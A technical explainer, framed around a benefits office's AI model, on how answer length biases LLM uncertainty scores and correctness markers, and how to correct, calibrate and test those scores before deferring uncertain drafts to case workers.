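|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

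The short answer ranks as safer on the raw scores, but the order reverses on the remainders. A threshold of 0.25 on the remainder would send the user only the long answer. This is the same as using a raw-score threshold that rises with length, from 1.15 at 10 tokens to 2.65 at 60.

The method works with any score, and the office doesn't have to mark any answers to fit the line. Vashurin and colleagues have published their code. The remainder is not a probability and can be negative, so the office still has to calibrate it before staff can read it as one.

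### Adding back the real effect of length

Subtracting the line removes all of the straight-line trend, including any part that reflects a real difference in correctness. For tasks where quality varies with length, Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a second line, this time to the quality of marked answers:

$$\hat q(T) = \delta T + \gamma, \qquad u_{\text{corrected}} = u - \hat u(T) - \hat q(T).$$

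If longer answers are worse, $\hat q$ falls with length, so subtracting it raises the uncertainty of long answers relative to short ones. Suppose the share of correct answers is $0.95 - 0.004T$, or 0.91 at 10 tokens and 0.71 at 60. The corrected scores are then 0.3 − 0.91 = −0.61 for the short answer and 0.2 − 0.71 = −0.51 for the long one, so the short answer ranks as safer again.

The office needs marks only to fit the second line, and can then apply the correction to new, unmarked answers. But it should first put uncertainty and quality on comparable scales, because if uncertainty scores range over tens of points, a 0.20 fall in accuracy would hardly change the ranking.

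### How much the correction helps

Vashurin and colleagues measured the gain in the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. They used the first version for translation and the second for summaries and school mathematics. The table shows average gains, with a range for translation because they measured translation quality in three ways.

| Score | Translation | News summaries | School mathematics |
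|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Per-token average (perplexity) | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Sampling entropy | 0.07 to 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Sampling entropy, length-normalized | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Lack of word overlap between samples | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

(Another summary in the paper, which compares the best scores before and after correction, prints identical figures for two of the translation measures. These averages are a safer guide.)

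Correcting for length improved sequence probability most on translation, where its length bias was strongest. On the quality measure COMET, its ratio rose from 0.35 to 0.44, averaged over three models and eight translation sets. Mean token entropy started higher, at 0.43, and rose to 0.52. An office that can see the model's full token probabilities should therefore try corrected entropy before sequence probability.

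The effect of correction varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. For Llama 3.1 8B, correcting sequence probability raised the ratio from 0.19 to 0.47 on Finnish translations but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.41 on one of the Russian sets. Correction can also harm a score that had little bias to begin with, such as word overlap, which fell from 0.45 to 0.41 on Llama's Czech translations.

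Vashurin and colleagues also tried curves in place of the straight line. On Llama's translations, a quadratic curve was slightly better than a line for sequence probability but lost more than half of the line's gain for mean token entropy. A cubic curve did about as well as the line overall.

### Removing bias or adding a length predictor

The gains on mathematics could come from removing a bias or from using length to predict errors. Ignoring constants, which don't affect the ranking, the second version is

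$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha + \delta)T.$$

The correction therefore only adds or subtracts a multiple of length. For Llama on school mathematics, the slope of accuracy on length was $\delta = -0.277$. If the correction uses the same normalized scales as the published slopes, it adds $0.277 - \alpha$ times the length.

| Score | Slope of the raw score, $\alpha$ | Added for length, $0.277 - \alpha$ | Gain in the ratio for Llama |
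|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token average | −0.109 | 0.386 | 0.08 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.098 | 0.375 | 0.06 |
| Sampling entropy, length-normalized | 0.096 | 0.181 | 0.02 |
| Lack of word overlap between samples | 0.219 | 0.058 | 0.00 |
| Sampling entropy | 0.273 | 0.004 | 0.00 |
| Sequence probability | 0.418 | −0.141 | 0.01 |

The scores that gained most were those to which the correction added the largest penalty for length. For the per-token average, 0.109 of the 0.386 penalty cancels the score's own downward slope. The other 0.277, which is most of the change, is a length predictor fitted to marked answers. The published results for mathematics don't include a test of subtracting the slope alone or of using length alone, so they can't show how much of the gain came from each part.

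An office can legitimately use length to predict errors if long answers really are wrong more often. But the prediction depends on that relation staying the same, and it transferred poorly between Althoubi's benchmarks. The fitted line can also reflect grading errors. In Althoubi's data, the grading program marked a response wrong if it couldn't match the response to one of the offered options, and such responses were systematically longer.

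The office can check whether a corrected score is better than length alone. *UMAS* (2026), which presents an uncertainty score for systems of several cooperating language models, predicts correctness from length and then adds its score. Across 20 test settings, length alone had an average AUROC of 0.663, and adding the score raised it by 0.056 on average. The gain was significant in 14 settings. On 2,347 test items in *Correct Choices, Failed Sequences* (2026), however, the difference between a model's confidence and length was too uncertain to show that confidence was better.

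### Learning a rule from the token probabilities

A total or an average can hide one very doubtful token among many easy ones. Gupta and colleagues keep more of the token-level information by sorting an answer's token log-probabilities and taking quantiles. The 0 quantile is the lowest value, and 80% of the tokens fall below the 0.8 quantile. This gives every answer the same number of inputs, whatever its length. Using the probabilities in their original order, padded with zeros, worked badly in many cases because the fifth token of one answer has no particular relation to the fifth token of another.

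No single quantile worked on every task. In French-to-English translation, the lowest value picked out repetitions and unknown characters, while the 0.8 quantile picked out short, uncertain outputs. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network on 20 quantiles, sequence probability and the per-token average. It learned to predict when the larger model would be right and the smaller one wrong on tasks where answers are marked right or wrong, and the difference in quality between their outputs on translation.

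The table shows the change in the area under the deferral curve compared with random deferral, for the same pair of FLAN-T5 models as before.

| Task | Sequence probability | Per-token average | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −13.1% | +3.6% | +15.5% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | −2.6% | −0.3% | +10.4% |
| German to French | 0.0% | +0.5% | +3.6% |
| French to English | +2.8% | −1.0% | +3.0% |
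| Questions in Indonesian | +7.4% | +3.9% | +2.2% |
| Questions in Swahili | +9.7% | −5.2% | +5.2% |

The learned rule beat the better of the two simple scores on nine of the 17 tasks, tied on two and lost on six, usually by very little. The six losses included all four tasks with fewer than 5,000 examples for training and validation. Most of the other tasks had about 10,000, so an office with a few hundred marked answers should expect less from this method.

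Some of the gain is unrelated to length, because the rule can learn not to defer TriviaQA questions that neither model gets right. To learn which questions its case workers also get wrong, the office would again need their independent answers. If it only wants to decide when to abstain, it could train the network to predict the assistant's errors, which requires grading only the assistant's answers.

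Quantiles can still depend on length. If each token has a 1% chance of being very doubtful, a 5-token answer contains such a token about 5% of the time and a 200-token answer about 87% of the time. The lowest token probability therefore tends to fall as answers get longer, and a rule that used it alone was again more likely to defer long translations.

### Giving more weight to the words that matter

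In the reply about rent help, "keep" matters more than "it". *MARS* (2024) gives each token $l$ of an answer with $T$ tokens the weight

$$w_l = \frac{1}{2T} + \frac{u_l}{2},$$

where the importance values $u_l$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The confidence is the product of the token probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. To find the importance values, a small language model that judges answers looks at the answer with one phrase hidden at a time, as *LUMOS* (2026) describes. The more the judgement changes, the more important the phrase.

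In the earlier example with three doubtful tokens, the average token probability was 0.80 for the 5-token answer and 0.96 for the 40-token one. If those three tokens get all the importance, the weighted confidence is 0.75 for the short answer and 0.82 for the long one. This exactly halves the gap on the logarithmic scale, because half of each weight still comes from the per-token average.

The office needs a model that recognizes the important words, though it doesn't need to mark its own answers. *ChemAU* (2025) reports that the models used for such weighting can't reliably identify the key terms in chemistry. They might also give too little weight to a term such as "non-dependant deduction", which can determine how much rent help a claimant gets.

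With enough marked answers, the office can learn the weighting instead. In *Do Not Design, Learn* (2024), a small language model learns to predict whether an answer is right. Its input is the question and the answer, with each answer token followed by its probability. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) trains the language model itself to estimate confidence, and finds no consistent relation between that confidence and answer length on a multiple-choice test. Letters to claimants vary much more in length than multiple-choice options, so the office would have to repeat this check on its own letters.

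### Calibrating each length group separately

The office can also sort its marked answers into short, medium and long, and fit a calibration map to each group. In the earlier example, 100 short and 100 long drafts had the same raw score, and a single map gave them all a confidence of 0.83. Separate maps can change the ranking of the drafts, which a single increasing map can't do. Here they give the short drafts 0.70 and the long ones 0.96. With a threshold of 0.85, the office now sends the 100 long drafts, 4 of which are wrong, instead of withholding all 200.

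An office that uses Chow's rule needs only one threshold on the separately calibrated confidence, but an office that has promised a maximum error rate for each length group needs separate thresholds as well as separate calibration.

The clearest test of separate thresholds comes from programs that detect AI-generated text, which also compare a score with a threshold. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) set the thresholds so that the detectors would wrongly flag 5% of human-written texts. One detector, Binoculars, compares how predictable a text is to two language models, and another uses the average log-probability of the text's tokens. The table shows the share of human-written texts that each of these two detectors flagged.

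| Tokens in the text | Binoculars, threshold set on 200-token texts | Binoculars, one threshold for 10 to 100 tokens | Log-probability, threshold set on 200-token texts | Either detector, separate threshold for each length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.6% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 5.0% |

The figures in the last column are averages over 300 random splits of the data. The rate on a single split typically differed from the average by about 1.7 points.

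Binoculars shows that subtracting a fitted line doesn't correct for differences in how widely scores vary at each length. Human texts had the same average score at every length, so a fitted line would have been flat and changed nothing. The threshold still failed, mainly because an average over 10 tokens varies much more than one over 200, so more short texts fell beyond the threshold. The per-token average of the assistant's answers could have the same problem, so the office should check the spread of scores at each length as well as their average.

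Wide groups can fail too, as the second column of figures shows. A single group for texts of 10 to 100 tokens flagged too many of the shortest texts and too few of the longest. But narrower groups need more marked answers, as do separate certificates for each subject.

Separate thresholds don't make a weak score more informative. Even with its own threshold, Binoculars caught only 10.5% of the machine-written texts at 10 tokens, compared with 59.1% at 200 tokens. Janga and Zhan therefore give no verdict for a length group when detection is too poor. The office could likewise defer every long letter if no threshold for long letters meets its error limit.

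Length groups can also hide differences between subjects. At 50 tokens, the log-probability threshold flagged 13.2% of human-written Wikipedia texts but only 0.8% of news texts. If the office calibrates by both length and subject, each answer belongs to two groups. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) notes that groups can be calibrated separately if they don't overlap, while overlapping groups call for multicalibration, which aims to make the confidence accurate in every group at once. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) defines groups on question-answer pairs, so a group could be "long answers" or "questions about childcare".

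### Using length as an input to the calibration map

Instead of dividing answers into groups, the office can add length to the Platt map:

$$\hat c = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b + d \log T\big).$$

Logistic regression on marked answers fits $d$ along with $a$ and $b$. If the short drafts in the last example have 5 tokens and the long ones 40, a $d$ near 1.12 turns their shared raw score into 0.70 and 0.96 respectively. This version uses all the marked answers together and avoids a jump at the edge of a group. It also fits the weights of the score and the length, whereas in the second version of UNCERTAINTY-LINE those weights depend on the scales of the two lines.

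Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, gave answer length to a more flexible model, a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The question-answering model was BERT, a small, old model that picks its answer from a passage. The forest's seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest answer probabilities. BERT's training questions came from one dataset, and half of the test questions came from another.

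| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest answer probability | 48.2% |
| Random forest trained on the original kind of question | 53.7% |
| Random forest also trained on a different kind of question | 56.1% |

The different questions used in training helped even though they did not come from the same dataset as the unfamiliar test questions. An office that expects new subjects should therefore include several subjects in its calibration set, even if it can't predict the next one. These results don't show how much of the gain came from answer length.

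### Answers longer than any in the calibration set

Suppose the office fitted the line $0.03T + 0.6$ to answers of up to 60 tokens, and the assistant writes a 300-token letter. The line predicts a score of 9.6. If the tokens after the sixtieth are mostly standard wording and add only 0.01 each, a typical letter scores 4.8. Its remainder is −4.8, far below the threshold of 0.25, so the letter passes whether or not its advice is right.

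The per-token average can fail in the opposite direction. In the example with three doubtful tokens, the average falls steeply as answers get longer and then levels off. A straight line through its values at 5 and 40 tokens drops below zero at about 47 tokens, but the real score can't be negative. Longer answers would then have large positive remainders, and the office would withhold them all.

| Method | What the office needs | What can happen with much longer answers |
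|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a line | Scores and lengths of unmarked answers | The remainder becomes far too low or far too high |
| Subtracting a line and adding back the quality trend | The same, plus marked answers | Both lines can be wrong, and predicted quality can fall below zero |
| Rule learned from quantiles | Thousands of marked answers, and the reviewers' answers too if it is to learn when they do better | The network gets combinations of quantiles it was not trained on |
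| Weighting by meaning | A model that recognizes the important words | One crucial fact gets a small share of the weight |
| Separate maps or thresholds | Marked answers in every length group | No group covers them, unless the last group has no upper limit |
| Length as an input | Marked answers of many lengths | A Platt map extends the trend, while a random forest treats them like the longest it was trained on |

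The Platt map in the example would give a 300-token letter a confidence above 0.99, because it extends the rise between 5 and 40 tokens to longer answers. Separate length groups make the gap in the marked answers easy to see. If the last group ends at the longest marked answer, the system can defer anything longer.

### Choosing a method

The office can start by plotting the score against length for a few hundred past answers, which doesn't require marking them. The plot shows whether the average score or its spread changes with length, but not whether such a change is bias.

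If the office has no marked answers, it should subtract a fitted line from its scores only when it has good reason to believe that correctness doesn't depend on length. That is the case for translation but not for letters about benefits, since complicated cases probably need longer letters. The office could instead use a score that only counts how many samples agree, which depends less directly on length, and defer a large share of cases to a human while it marks its first few hundred answers.

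Once the office has 300 marked answers, it can compare error rates in the shortest and longest thirds. If about 10% of the answers are wrong, a difference of less than 8 percentage points between two groups of 100 could easily be chance. If the rates look similar and the office has no other reason to expect a difference, it can subtract the linear trend with length from the scores and fit one ordinary Platt map to the remainder. If the rates clearly differ, it should add length as an input to the map and compare the result with a map that uses length alone, because the score isn't worth computing if it doesn't improve on length.

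With a few hundred marked answers in each length group, the office can fit a separate map for each group, which also allows for a different spread at each length. It should add separate thresholds if it has promised an error limit for every group. The learned quantile rule is worth trying once the office has thousands of marked answers. To use the rule for deferral, the office also needs the case workers' own answers to the same questions.

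With any of these methods, the office should fit the correction on different questions from those it uses to certify the threshold. It should also defer answers longer than any it has marked, and refit the correction whenever a new prompt changes the length of the assistant's answers.

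## Testing whether a score is fit for the decision

To test whether a corrected score is better than the old one, the office has to mark a batch of answers right or wrong. Marking by hand is slow, so researchers usually use a correctness function, which marks answers automatically. If the function wrongly marks down long answers more often than short ones, and the score also rates long answers as more uncertain, the score will look better than it is because it partly predicts the function's mistakes.

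### How word overlap treats long answers

ROUGE-L, a common correctness function, compares an answer with a reference answer. It counts the words in the longest sequence that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps. Recall is that count divided by the length of the reference, and precision is the count divided by the length of the answer. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, and several studies count an answer as correct if its F1 is at least 0.5.

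Suppose a claimant asks how long she has to report a new job, and the reference answer is "four weeks".

| Answer | Really right? | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | yes | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Six weeks | no | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| You have four weeks to report the new job | yes | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| Either four weeks or six weeks | no | 0.50 | 1.0 |

At the usual threshold, F1 marks the short wrong answer as correct and the correct full-sentence answer as wrong. Requiring a recall of 1 fixes both mistakes, because recall doesn't depend on the answer's length, but it also marks an answer that names two deadlines as correct.

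### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose the assistant gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and 80 of each are right. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so its AUROC as an uncertainty score is 0.5. Another score, which does not depend on length, has a true AUROC of 0.75. The marker then marks 30 of the right answers as wrong.

| Score | AUROC with correct marks | The 30 are half short, half long | All 30 are long |
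|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| A score that ignores length | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the last column, a useless score does better than a good one. The marker made the same number of mistakes in both cases, but in the second case they could be predicted from length.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, give the general argument. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the marker's errors have nothing to do with the score once the true correctness is known, their formula simplifies to

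$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5).$$

In the example, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 40/70, so the second score's lead over guessing shrinks from 0.25 to 0.14. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so their order stays the same as long as $a + b$ is above 1. (In a small test, chance can still change it.)

The formula does not hold when the marker's errors depend on the score. If the marker tends to pass wrong answers scored as confident, or to fail right answers scored as uncertain, the measured AUROC is too high. The opposite errors make it too low. A marker that penalizes length therefore raises the measured AUROC of sequence probability and tends to lower that of the per-token average.

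*UMAS* contains a rough check of the harmless case. It marked the same answers under seven definitions of correctness, which differed mainly in how they extracted the final answer from the text. Replacing the default method, a language model, with simple pattern matching lowered the AUROC of the UMAS score from 0.779 to 0.695 and that of its best rival from 0.644 to 0.592. Their margins over random guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5, shrank by 30% and 36%, close to the equal shrinkage the formula predicts. The UMAS score ranked first under all seven definitions.

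### Changing only the marker

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores on four models with about 7 billion parameters each and four sets of factual questions. They asked the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence and marked the answers with seven correctness functions. Some counted shared words, some compared embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and others used a judging model to compare the answer with the reference answer.

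They also tested the number of tokens and the number of characters as uncertainty scores. These two were competitive with the real uncertainty scores when word overlap or embeddings were used to mark the answers, but came last when judging models were used. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity and the probes also changed greatly from one marker to another, so a study could have recommended a different score just by choosing a different marker.

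To find out which automatic marking method was most reliable, Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Two models matched the human marks best: Qwen2.5-72B, which was given written instructions, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts. ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1 came next. Most of the word-overlap and embedding methods did poorly, partly because some thresholds gave nearly every answer the same mark and the best threshold varied with the question set and with how wordy the answers were.

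Probes can pick up a marker's bias in a second way, because they learn from marked answers. If the office trains a probe on answers marked by word overlap and tests it on more answers marked the same way, the probe can score well by learning which correct answers the marker marks as wrong.

This is strong evidence that marking errors can change how the scores rank, though it comes from small models and short answers. The human marks also don't catch errors in the reference answers, because the annotators were told to ignore their own knowledge and judge whether an answer meant the same as the reference. If a benefits office's reference answer gave last year's earnings limit, annotators following those instructions would pass an answer that repeated it.

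### What judging models get wrong

If the same model produces the score and judges the answers, its errors can affect both. Suppose the assistant wrongly answers that the claimant would keep her rent help, and the office scores this answer with P(True). The model gives "True" a high probability. If the same model then judges the answer, it may mark it correct because of the same error, which makes P(True) look better than it is. A reference answer makes this less likely because the judge can compare the assistant's answer with it. Santilli and colleagues also expect the effect to be limited as long as judging errors are rare, but the office can avoid most of it by using a judge from another developer.

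Features other than length can also affect both a score and a marker. Santilli and colleagues suggest that a judge and a model's stated confidence might both respond to vocabulary or writing style, which would be much harder to notice. They recommend checking any judge against human marks before using it on a new task.

Neither judging model seemed to depend on length when the answers were one sentence long. Length might matter for a three-paragraph letter, and research on translation gives some reason to expect that it would.

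### Length bias in translation metrics

Many translation studies use a quality estimator, a model that rates a translation without seeing a human reference. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested six in *Penalizing Length*, two trained for the purpose and four that used a language model as a judge. They took professionally corrected translations and joined one to five consecutive passages from the same document. They treated these translations as error-free, so adding a passage should not lower the rating.

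All six estimators rated the five-passage texts lower than the one-passage texts in all ten languages. On a 100-point scale, where one minor error takes off 4 points, ratings fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points with the trained estimator MetricX-24 and by 5.4 to 13.5 points with a judge based on Qwen3-8B. Longer texts may contain a few more small errors that the professionals missed, but Zhang and colleagues think the drops are too large to be explained this way.

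A second experiment compared shorter and longer translations of the same text, using 1,759 pairs that two professional annotators had independently rated as equal. The trained estimators generally favoured the shorter version, in up to 60% of cases on average. Two small judging models were close to neutral, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the longer version in about 58% of cases. A judge can therefore score a text lower for containing more correct material and still favour the longer of two equivalent texts.

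MetricX-24's penalty seems to come from training data with too few long, error-free examples. Training the model to predict errors per unit of length reduced the penalty, but larger versions of the model were not reliably less biased in the second experiment.

Zhang and colleagues' results are relevant to studies that test uncertainty scores on translation, although their own study did not examine such scores. Vashurin and colleagues concluded that translation quality is largely independent of length, based on three quality measures, including COMET. Zhang and colleagues found some length bias in two relatives of COMET, CometKiwi and xCOMET. They found less, but still some, in versions of MetricX-24 that use a human reference.

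If the measures used by Vashurin and colleagues also penalize length, they made sequence probability look better than it is, and the published gains from removing its length trend are too small. The gains for the per-token average, which favours long translations, would be too large. The slopes of the scores against length don't depend on any quality measure, so the evidence that sequence probability rises steeply with length is unaffected. Someone would have to repeat part of the test with human ratings of short and long translations to settle the size of the gains.

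### Comparing answers of similar length

Even when answers are graded perfectly, a score may predict errors mainly because wrong answers tend to be longer. Researchers can check for this, as Agnimo and colleagues did, by grouping answers of similar length, computing the AUROC within each group and averaging the results.

*U-Space* did this with ten length groups, for three reasoning models with roughly 24 to 31 billion parameters and four benchmarks of 1,000 questions each. It also presents its own score, which multiplies mean token entropy by a measure of how strongly the model's activations point towards words that express doubt. TokUR, another score in the table, makes small random changes to the model's weights and measures how the token probabilities change.

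| Score | AUROC, all lengths together | AUROC, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Per-token average | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| The score from *U-Space* | 0.711 | 0.692 |

Answer length alone beat semantic entropy when all the answers were pooled, but was close to guessing among answers of similar length. Among those answers, TokUR lost about half of its lead over guessing and fell behind mean token entropy. An office that had looked only at the first column might have chosen TokUR, which needs five extra runs of the model, over mean token entropy, which takes almost no extra computation.

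*UMAS* found a similar drop in its systems of several cooperating models. With four length groups, the AUROC of length alone fell from 0.663 to 0.560, sequence probability fell from 0.621 to 0.584, and the UMAS score fell from 0.745 to 0.693. The per-token average rose slightly, from 0.560 to 0.579, probably because grouping by length removes its bias towards long answers. Length may have kept more of its AUROC than in *U-Space* because *UMAS* used four groups rather than ten, so answers within each group varied more in length.

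A score that performs worse under this control can still be useful, because length can be legitimate evidence of error. The control shows how much the score adds beyond length, which the office could easily have counted itself.

The AUROC within a group also doesn't show whether a score penalizes every long answer by the same amount, because that penalty doesn't change the ranking. The office therefore also needs each group's error rate at the threshold it will use.

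### Adding words that change nothing

Grouping can't fully separate length from difficulty, because the longer answers within a group may still belong to harder questions. The padding experiment in *U-Space* avoids this problem by changing only the length. Gemma 4 first answered 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, without any reasoning. The experimenters then inserted a count of "1, 2, 3" and so on before the same answer, at 100 different lengths up to 20,000 tokens, and checked each time that the answer was still the model's most probable one.

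The total negative log-probability and TokUR rose with the length of the count. The per-token average and mean token entropy moved towards their values for the count alone, whose tokens are easy to predict. Two scores that each depend on a single position changed much less. One used the probability of the first token, and the other the activations at the end of the reasoning.

Counting is unlike real reasoning, and 24 easy questions on one model can't show how large the effect would be in practice. But the office could use the same method without grading any drafts, by adding the same standard paragraph on reporting new wages to 50 of them, scoring them again and counting how many cross the threshold. Since the advice stays the same, the added words must have caused each crossing.

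### A test for the benefits office

No single published study tests all the parts of the decision together, but the office can combine those parts in its own test. Suppose it collects 1,000 recent questions and runs them through the assistant with the model and prompt it intends to use. Of the answers, 500 are short, with 80 of those wrong, and 500 are long, with 120 of those wrong. The office wants to send out 750 answers and defer the other 250 questions. A question with a short answer takes a case worker 5 minutes and one with a long answer takes 15, as before.

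| Rule for choosing the 750 | Wrong answers sent | Selective risk | Risk among short answers | Risk among long answers | Case workers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 150 | 20.0% | 16.0% | 24.0% | 42 hours |
| Length alone: defer half of the long ones | 140 | 18.7% | 16.0% | 24.0% | 63 hours |
| Score before the length correction | 78 | 10.4% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 54 hours |
| Score after the correction | 60 | 8.0% | 7.7% | 8.3% | 44 hours |

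A score should beat the length rule, which is the baseline, and both versions here do so easily. If the office sent out about 140 wrong answers using a score, it could count words instead or look for a better score.

The two versions of the score could have the same AUROC within each length group, but their thresholds fall in different places. The uncorrected score sends 60 more short answers and 60 fewer long ones, which adds 18 wrong answers and 10 hours of case workers' time. The office would see this only by testing at its intended coverage and splitting the results by length. If a supplier reports results for "selective prediction", the office should also ask what the phrase means, because *UMAS* uses it for picking the least uncertain of five attempts, with no abstaining.

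The test questions must not be ones used to fit the correction, the calibration map or the threshold. Published results on other subjects are a poor substitute, especially for probes. In *U-Space*, linear and neural-network probes had an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82 on the benchmark they were trained on, and 0.60 to 0.69 on the others. The office should also include failed responses in the test. *U-Space* left out responses that reached the length limit or contained no recognizable answer, which removed about 7% of Qwen3.5's responses to one mathematics benchmark. A claimant who receives half a letter still needs help, so the office has to decide whether its system catches such cases and count them accordingly.

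Case workers should mark the answers without seeing the scores. If they have time for only 300, the office can use a judging model for the rest, after checking how well its marks agree with theirs on short answers and on long answers separately. If the model fails 5% of the correct short answers and 15% of the correct long ones, its overall agreement may look good, but its marks will make any score that penalizes length look better than it is. The office could also give the model shorter and longer versions of the same correct letter and check that both pass.

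The number of answers people have marked limits what error rate the office can promise. With 60 errors among 750 answers and a threshold fixed beforehand, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 9.8%. If people had marked only 300 questions, with 225 answers sent and the same 8% error rate, the bound would be about 11.6%, and the office could not certify a limit of 10%. Separate bounds for short and long answers would be even looser.

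Finally, the office can test the human review by giving case workers a sample of the 250 deferred questions, without the assistant's drafts, and recording how long they take and how often they are wrong. If they get 15% wrong instead of the 5% assumed earlier, they would give about 38 wrong answers across all 250 questions instead of 13. The assistant's drafts were wrong on 140 of those questions, so review would still prevent about 102 errors. At 20 hours per error, that would save about 2,000 hours and take about 44 hours of the case workers' time.
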